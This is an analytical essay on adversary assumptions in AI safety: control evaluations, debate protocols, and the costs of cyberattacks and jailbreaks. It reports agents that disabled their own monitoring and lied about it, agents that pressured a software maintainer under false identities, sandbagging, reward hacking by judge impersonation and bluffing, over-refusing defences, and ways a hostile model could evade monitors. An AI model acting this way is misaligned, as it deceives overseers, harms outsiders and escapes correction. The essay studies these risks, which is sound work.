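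| Hostile with ability beyond what testers can imitate | None that relies on imitating it | Only claims that hold whatever the model tries | Whether the model is safe for most useful work |

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's backups. A developer who assumes the model is well-meaning and competent will look for the person who asked it to. One who thinks the model makes mistakes will count similar deletions and try to make them rarer. If the model may be hostile, the developer also has to check what else it did that day. If it may also be more capable than its testers, it could even have falsified the activity log.

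In the last case the developer has few options. It can restrict the model so tightly that the model's skill doesn't help it, rely on evidence about the model's intentions after all, or not use the model at all. Researchers have also proposed ways for people to check work they couldn't do themselves, such as debate between two models, but these methods require their own assumptions about how capable each side is.

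### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI's account of two incidents in October 2026 shows how hard it is to establish intent, even for a company that can read its agents' records. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent doing repair work disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the second incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating and falsely denied it when the user asked. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

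OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents too determined to finish the job. The other possibility, according to Zorz (2026) in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, is a specific tendency to evade the monitors that look for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI plans to compare agents' behaviour in paired tests. For example, an agent could be given the same task twice, once with a misalignment monitor as the obstacle and once with an unrelated check. An agent that removed both equally often would look over-persistent, while one that mostly removed the monitor would be more worrying.

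Persistence explains the false denial less well, because the work was already finished. But the agent had passed the job to a second agent, so it may have misreported what happened without meaning to deceive the user. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

The incidents support the first premise but expose a gap in how testers might apply the second. A control evaluation that keeps the monitor connected throughout can't show what would happen if an agent disconnected it. The permitted actions have to include changing the safeguards and starting other programs that lack them. In several cases, OpenAI was still monitoring an agent but not the new deployment that the agent had launched. It now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically terminate any work that falls short, which is sensible whether the agents were hostile or merely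 careless.

Intent matters again once a monitor has caught something. People who jailbreak a chatbot can come back with new accounts, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw every copy after a single alarming discovery. If a monitor misses a fraction m of harmful attempts, independently, and the developer withdraws the model after k catches, the chance that at least one attempt gets through first is

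1 − (1 − m)^k

If a monitor misses 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets past it before the developer acts is 1% if the developer acts on the first catch, and 18% if it acts on the twentieth. A developer that keeps treating catches as honest mistakes therefore loses much of the benefit of a good monitor. According to Zorz, OpenAI gave neither October case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

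### The UK institute's test and other breaches

The most serious documented case outside a company happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was normal in such tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

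Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 (21%) of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left for them. A control evaluation that treats each run as a separate opponent would miss this kind of cooperation.

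AISI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. Errors in the set-up made some runs seem impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed the agents toward more extreme measures. AISI doesn't think these errors fully explain what happened, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. It couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

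The maintainer faced much the same deception that a hostile model might have used, although neither organisation's explanation requires a model that wanted to harm anyone. An agent with a harmless goal may choose harmful means and then hide what it did because discovery would interfere with that goal. "Well-meaning but error-prone" is therefore misleading if it suggests only clumsy, visible mistakes.

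Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents are better explained by the models' belief that they were in a simulation. Correct information might have prevented the breaches, but it would help less with a model that knows its target is real and continues anyway.

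Better behavior in newer models doesn't settle the question of their intent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If they recognized the test, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

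One of Anthropic's four breaches happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found the other three, but it missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. For a developer that relies on catching a hostile model early, that seven-month delay is more useful to know than a monitor's accuracy on test examples.

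The incidents also show limits to the second premise, that safeguards against a hostile model protect against a well-meaning one. A red team playing a careful saboteur would probably avoid conspicuous attacks on strangers, so a test that counts only sabotage inside the company could miss the kind of harm AISI saw. A weekly review might come soon enough to stop a gradual attempt to corrupt safety research, but too late to keep a careless agent from deleting a database in a second. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that relying on detection afterwards "will not be enough". AISI now intends to monitor tests as they run and to limit in advance what an agent could do outside its task.

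### Whether the stand-in is as able as the model

The third premise, that testers can measure a model's ability, partly depends on the model's intentions, about which a control evaluation is supposed to make no assumptions. A hostile model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The tester would then choose a red team that was too weak, and the safeguards would pass. Further training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show at first, but nobody can be sure it brings out all of them.

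The choice of stand-in also matters because each kind may be weaker than the model in some way. A skilled person may plan better than a current model but can't match its speed or run as a thousand copies. Retraining a model to be hostile may reduce its ability. An older model is convenient but may be less able than the one it represents. If developers can't find an equally able stand-in, they can use a stronger one, or give a weaker one advantages such as more time and full knowledge of the safeguards.

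A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) still judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught a model that wrote down similar plans. That judgement needs rechecking with every new model, since a more capable one might need to write down less.

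Experts with access to a company's own data can still disagree about what its models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute is about the ability to do research, not to evade oversight, though a model that can do a researcher's work may also be better at undermining oversight.

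### What company risk reports assume

Anthropic's reports on its own models combine a claim about intent with one about ability. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4, and the *Sabotage Risk Report* covered Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, an early member of the Mythos family. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

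| Model | Assumed intent | Assumed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | No consistent dangerous goals ("moderately confident") | Can't reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed |
| Opus 4.6 | No dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Can't undermine the tests of its own alignment |
| Mythos Preview | No dangerous, coherent goals, but willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks | Too weak at deception to invalidate the evidence |
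| Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed | Strong covert capabilities "unlikely" |

"Covert capabilities" means the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. A safety argument can claim both that a model lacks this ability and that it isn't misaligned. Making both claims seems safer than making one, since either, if true, might be enough to prevent a disaster. But the claims aren't independent, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that could hide bad behaviour. As an example with invented numbers, a model might have a 10% chance of strong covert capabilities and a 5% chance of severe hidden misalignment. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5%. If the chance of hidden misalignment were 30% in a model that could hide it, the chance of both would be 3%, six times as high.

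In the August report, Anthropic is also less confident in its safeguards when it assumes the worst about a model's intent. It considers its measures likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" if a model is severely misaligned across many situations and nobody has noticed. Its overall case therefore depends a good deal on the claim that such a model probably doesn't exist, so it is not a pure control argument. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility of stronger covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, and the risk that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

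Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would need several attempts to cause reversible harm inside the company, and that the company's monitors would probably catch at least one of them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one in five would be 97%. But if the monitors always caught half of all kinds of sabotage and never caught the other half, a model that picked one kind at random and repeated it would have a 50% chance of never being caught, however often it tried. A hostile model that knew which kinds the monitors missed could avoid detection entirely by using only those.

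An unchanged model can look more dangerous once people have seen more of what it does. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the alignment risk "very low". By August it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Both assessments included Mythos 5.

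Outside reviewers have broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but not all of its reasons. METR (2025) considered it unlikely but theoretically possible that Opus 4 was doing misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without making this obvious in the tests. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent accidents but weak evidence against a hostile model that waits for a better opportunity.

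The reassurance a review provides also depends on what the reviewers could see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't check whether the monitors work.

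OpenAI has put more emphasis on learning from use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods, whose limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring it. This approach suits a well-meaning but error-prone model, whose failures are likely to be visible and small enough to learn from. It is riskier with a hostile model, which might behave well until it could do serious damage. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for customers who build agents with its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. A customer whose agent can make large payments therefore needs a check that runs before a payment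 is sent.

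## Oversight by debate: how strong each side is assumed to be

A check before each payment helps only if the checker can tell a bad payment from a good one. When a model's work is too hard for its overseers to judge, they need an oversight protocol, a procedure in which people or weaker models check the work of a stronger one. Debate is a prominent example. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides who won. Its inventors intended debate mainly for training. The winner earns the reward, so a model should learn to give answers it can defend against an equally able opponent.

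*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In its example, a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge favours Bali until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters play well, that line is evidence about all the others, because either debater would have raised a better objection if there had been one.

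Whether the claim is true depends on how able Alice, Bob and the judge are. Each theorem about debate makes different assumptions about them.

### Perfect players and a limited judge

The 2018 theorem concerns a judge that can only run for polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class that computer scientists call P. If one AI system may show it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP. With two debaters taking turns, Alice wins if

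there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a statement x₂ such that … the judge accepts

When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, this covers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. An amateur can't work that out alone, but can learn the answer by watching two perfect players and seeing who wins.

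Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could settle the number of primes below 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until, after 100 rounds, a single number remains. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs to make to the debate grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

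The debaters have a harder job, because Bob has to know the true counts to say which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding them takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with n binary digits, which is more than 10^150 steps at n = 1,000. The theorem allows this because it assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

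### Limiting the honest side

Giving both debaters unlimited computing power assumes a lot about the honest one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the argument, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step is false, and an honest Bob can find it by redoing the steps. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because every step is small enough for Bob to check. It doesn't help a dishonest Bob either, because any step he names will turn out to be correct.

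Human judgement is less consistent than arithmetic, so the analysis also covers judges who give each answer with some probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out, claiming a 75% chance that a person would call its method clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call the method clearly flawed. The number of judgements needed to check a disputed step grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in the individual judgements can change the conclusion. For an argument of 1,000 steps, K can be about 1,000 at worst, and checking one step would then take more judgements than reading the whole argument. Debate saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, here about 32.

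The published protocol isn't ready for use even when K is 1, because its formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. That figure comes from a proof, and a practical version could presumably work with far fewer.

A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end, given enough patience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to break the argument into parts and expand only the part they disagree about, as in the prime-counting example.

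### One false step in a thousand

When a debate breaks an argument into parts, a dishonest debater can hide an error among them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check one step. How much the debate helps depends on what Bob knows:

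| What Bob can do | Chance that the judge checks the false step |
|---|---|
| Name the false step | 100% |
| Narrow it down to 20 steps | 5% |
| Pick the right half 90% of the time, in ten rounds of halving | 35% |
| Tell only that there is an error somewhere | 0.1% |

In the last row, the judge does no better than picking a step at random. Bob may be certain that the argument is wrong and still lose. The judge can't take Bob's word, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Penalties would not easily deter Alice either. By the formula for covert adversaries, a 0.1% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is more than 999 times the gain.

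This can happen even when both debaters know that the conclusion is false. If a large number is the product of two secret primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and say that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of her claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which.

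### Putting odds on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities that they are true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge what is left. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she names the direction of the error correctly.

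In the 1,000-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. Every step then has a 99.9% chance of being true, even though the argument as a whole has no chance of being correct. If Alice can't find the false step either, she will almost certainly pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for that step is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

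If Alice secretly knew where the flaw was, she could still exploit Bob's ignorance of it. The theorem therefore assumes that Bob can consult Alice's strategy and use somewhat more computing power than she does. The 2023 protocol holds against a liar with unlimited computing power, but this one protects against a dishonest Alice only if Bob has these advantages.

This requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of its claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are correlated, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to be true, a 1% chance of error in each step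 could give the conclusion a 12% chance of failing, and in a chain of 1,000 steps that chance could reach 100%.

Stability ensures that an honest Alice can win. Without it, Bob could defeat a sound argument by expressing slight doubt about many of its claims. A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, so the researchers describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. The protocol rejects a true answer if every argument for it that Alice can produce is unstable. (The researchers corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the original theorem.)

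The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction. If Alice splits the 1,000-step chain in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each split, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/2^11, or about 1/2,000. Bob's estimates must be more precise than that to expose a dishonest Alice. The computing required grows with the square of the precision, so it increases by a factor of about four million. Checking all 1,000 steps would take less computing.

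| Protocol | Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | Unlimited computing, perfect play | The same | Polynomial time, correct on the last claim | None |
| Doubly-efficient, 2023 | Polynomial time | Unlimited computing | Right about one step, or right on average over many samples | Alice can write out the full argument in a form people could check |
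| Prover-estimator, 2025 | A prover that can answer all its own claims, or an estimator with somewhat more computing than the prover | A prover of limited ability, or an estimator of any ability | Correct on the last claim | For a true answer, a stable argument |

### Judges who make mistakes

None of these theorems covers a judge who can be tricked. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open question whether debate could work when the judge is wrong about some of the questions. Real judges get tired, start with opinions and favor confident speakers, and a debater trying to win has a reason to exploit these weaknesses.

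Early experiments with judges gave mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 did not significantly improve people's answers to reading-comprehension questions. Later studies had more success when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and less without that advantage. In that kind of test, the debaters may help by quoting the hidden text rather than by exposing each other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that a model judge answered more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge, a setup called consultancy that is the usual baseline, had no such benefit.

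The largest recent experiment with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main test, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

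This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 judges, and in groups that small, the final 9-point difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%. Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3%, by combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote.

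Model judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how far rhetoric could sway people. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30%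 of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely than the others to side with it.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to rhetoric already selected for its effect on judges. Training a debater to win would select rhetoric in a similar way, over many more attempts.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. Each story had the same speaking order in every debate, so the true side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

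In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a model judge. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge's score was the average of how well it recognized correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them.

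Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so the developer might also save money by stopping there. A large gap in ability doesn't always help, though. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

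### What debaters learn in training

All the recent experiments above used models that were prompted to debate rather than trained to win. The theorems assume players who have found their best strategies, so experiments with trained models test them more closely.

Training a model against a judge without an opponent can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing the task well. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on mathematics using its own verdicts on its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

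Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent would prevent it. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. The model in training played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge then decided whether Alice's answer was correct. If the judge gave Alice a reward of r, Bob got 1 − r. The baseline was the same training without Bob.

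Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the rewards kept rising. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

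Bob was a less careful critic than the theory might suggest. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward length, and accuracy collapsed. The reported results come from trials that limited critiques to 150 words. Bob still made some valid objections but also quibbled over the wording of problems, and with an even weaker judge it invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of that judge's weakness.

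Another of their experiments bears on the claim that lies are harder to defend. They rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly. A separate test showed that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so persuading this judge of the truth was evidently harder than recognizing it.

These players do not much resemble the optimal ones in the theorems. There, Bob has no winning reply to a correct answer, but the trained Bob sometimes won by bluffing. Comparisons of earlier and later versions suggested that both players had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. They may have found their best strategies, or this training method may have been unable to find better ones.

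In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that Bob's honesty matters little, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer from the debate once training is over. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who should make the strongest possible case whatever the truth. The protocol has worked as long as Alice learns to give correct answers, even if Bob lies.

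The reply is convincing for training. Suppose Bob's bluffs lead the judge to reject 30% of correct answers, and the judge also accepts 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, so Alice still has good reason to be correct. But if Bob finds a bluff that makes the judge reject 95% of all answers, whether right or wrong, Alice has nothing to learn from. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that Bob was hacking the judge, and that limiting Bob's words may also keep out valid criticism. They have so far shown the benefit only for mathematics, but the hope is to use debate for work that has no answer key.

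A developer who used the same debate to decide whether an agent may take a risky action would be worse off, because one wrong answer in five would get through. Every theorem about debate also assumes that both sides are trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They suggest starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude, and then sometimes running full debates after release to catch bad behaviour. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover, which would have no opponent to collude with.

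## How to tell that the wrong opponent was assumed

A deployed safeguard can keep running with no sign that its adversary model has stopped being true, whereas a debate theorem states what its players must be able to do, so anyone relying on it can check whether real systems fit. A developer can't tell from last year's attack success rate whether attackers have since bought better tools, a filter is turning away thousands of nurses, or a user whom nobody considered an opponent is being harmed. The developer has to look for evidence of each error in a different place.

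### Skill and labour for sale

Many adversary models assume that skilled attackers are scarce. Expert hackers leave most small companies alone partly because experts are few, expensive and busy with better targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives reason to doubt that this scarcity will last. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

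AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so these prices apply to an attacker who has already got past them. The network had automated controls but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The sample is also small. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

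An outsider would therefore pay more than $168. If active defenders stopped 19 attempts in 20, each success would cost about $3,360 in model use, plus whatever it took to get past the safeguards. That cost could still change which targets are worth attacking. If a human team would charge $20,000 for the same job, a bounded-rational criminal relying on one would ignore a firm that might pay a $5,000 ransom, but would attack it at the lower cost.

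The clearest warning sign is a hard test that suddenly becomes easy. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which it expected to last much longer, but two models solved it the first time it was used. Some skills are still scarce, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges rated "Elite".

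Real attackers have mostly used AI for labour. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a report that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November. Since September, the agency had seen a marked rise in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for red teams that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Attackers ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

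The NCSC's report and AISI's test together undermine the assumption that nobody will bother to look for a small mistake. An agent may now take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen and that the attacks are still easy to detect, so its report doesn't show that criminals are getting into well-defended companies for $168.

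To correct the adversary model, a developer should raise the assumed number of tries and hours of work before raising the assumed level of skill, and give its red team the same agents that attackers use. AISI plans to test future models both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which will measure separately how hard it is to break in and how hard it is to move around afterwards. The developer should also revise the assumed number of accounts to account for resellers. Closing a reseller's account may barely inconvenience the buyers, who can go to another reseller without ever passing an identity check.

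A developer can also estimate when today's most advanced abilities will reach people who face no safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held, an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. These dates are a reason to prepare, but they aren't a reliable forecast, because AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

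### One discovery, many attackers

Discovering a jailbreak may take weeks of practice with language models, but once someone publishes it, other people only have to copy some text to use it. In Gray Swan's competition figures, only about a quarter of participants ever broke a model. If one of them had published a reusable technique, the rest could have broken a model too.

The same is true of the cost. Let F be the cost of finding a jailbreak, n the number of times people use it before the developer blocks it, and v the cost of each attack once the jailbreak works:

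average cost per attack = F/n + v

Suppose F, the one-time cost of finding a jailbreak, is $14,000, close to FAR.AI's lower limit for a random search against the strongest models it tested, and v, the cost of each use, is the $168 from AISI's test. An attacker who keeps the jailbreak secret and uses it once pays $14,168. If people use it 100 times, the average cost per use falls to $308, and at 1,000 uses it is $182. A developer that blocks the jailbreak after ten uses keeps the average at $1,568, so fast patching is valuable even if it doesn't make the next jailbreak harder to find. People who copy a free jailbreak pay only v, because someone else has already paid F.

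People can copy a jailbreak without knowing the subject, so the right opponent to assume is often someone like a novice in biology who has an expert jailbreaker's prompts. A red team of only novices would underestimate this opponent, while a team of biologists would overestimate how well the opponent could use the answers.

A developer can detect copying by looking for the same unusual text in prompts from unrelated accounts. Once it finds a match, it should assume that every user has the jailbreak until a patch works, and recalculate the risk on that basis. F may fall as well, because AISI's method from February 2026 can generate universal jailbreaks automatically.

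### What excessive caution costs

Assuming too strong an opponent also does damage, which users usually notice before the security team does. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. They counted the unsafe prompts each model answered and the ordinary requests it refused, then tested its accuracy and measured the resources it needed to run.

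The table gives some of their results for Qwen2-7B, a small Chinese model. The last column shows how many extra harmless requests are refused for each extra harmful one stopped, under the added assumption that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Defence | How it works | Unsafe prompts answered | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | 1.6% | |
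| Perplexity filter | Rejects statistically odd text | 14.0% | 43.3% | 417,000 |
| LlamaGuard | A second model checks the answer | 14.0% | 3.2% | 16,000 |
| SmoothLLM | Runs several altered copies of the prompt | 11.0% | 3.5% | 4,800 |
| Intention Analysis | The model first works out what the user wants | 9.0% | 9.8% | 13,700 |
| Self-Defend | The model first checks the request for danger | 0.5% | 36.6% | 24,100 |

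The differences of one percentage point amount to two or three prompts and could easily be chance. Self-Defend's improvement is much too large to be chance, but Self-Defend would also refuse more than a third of ordinary requests, which only a very serious harm could justify.

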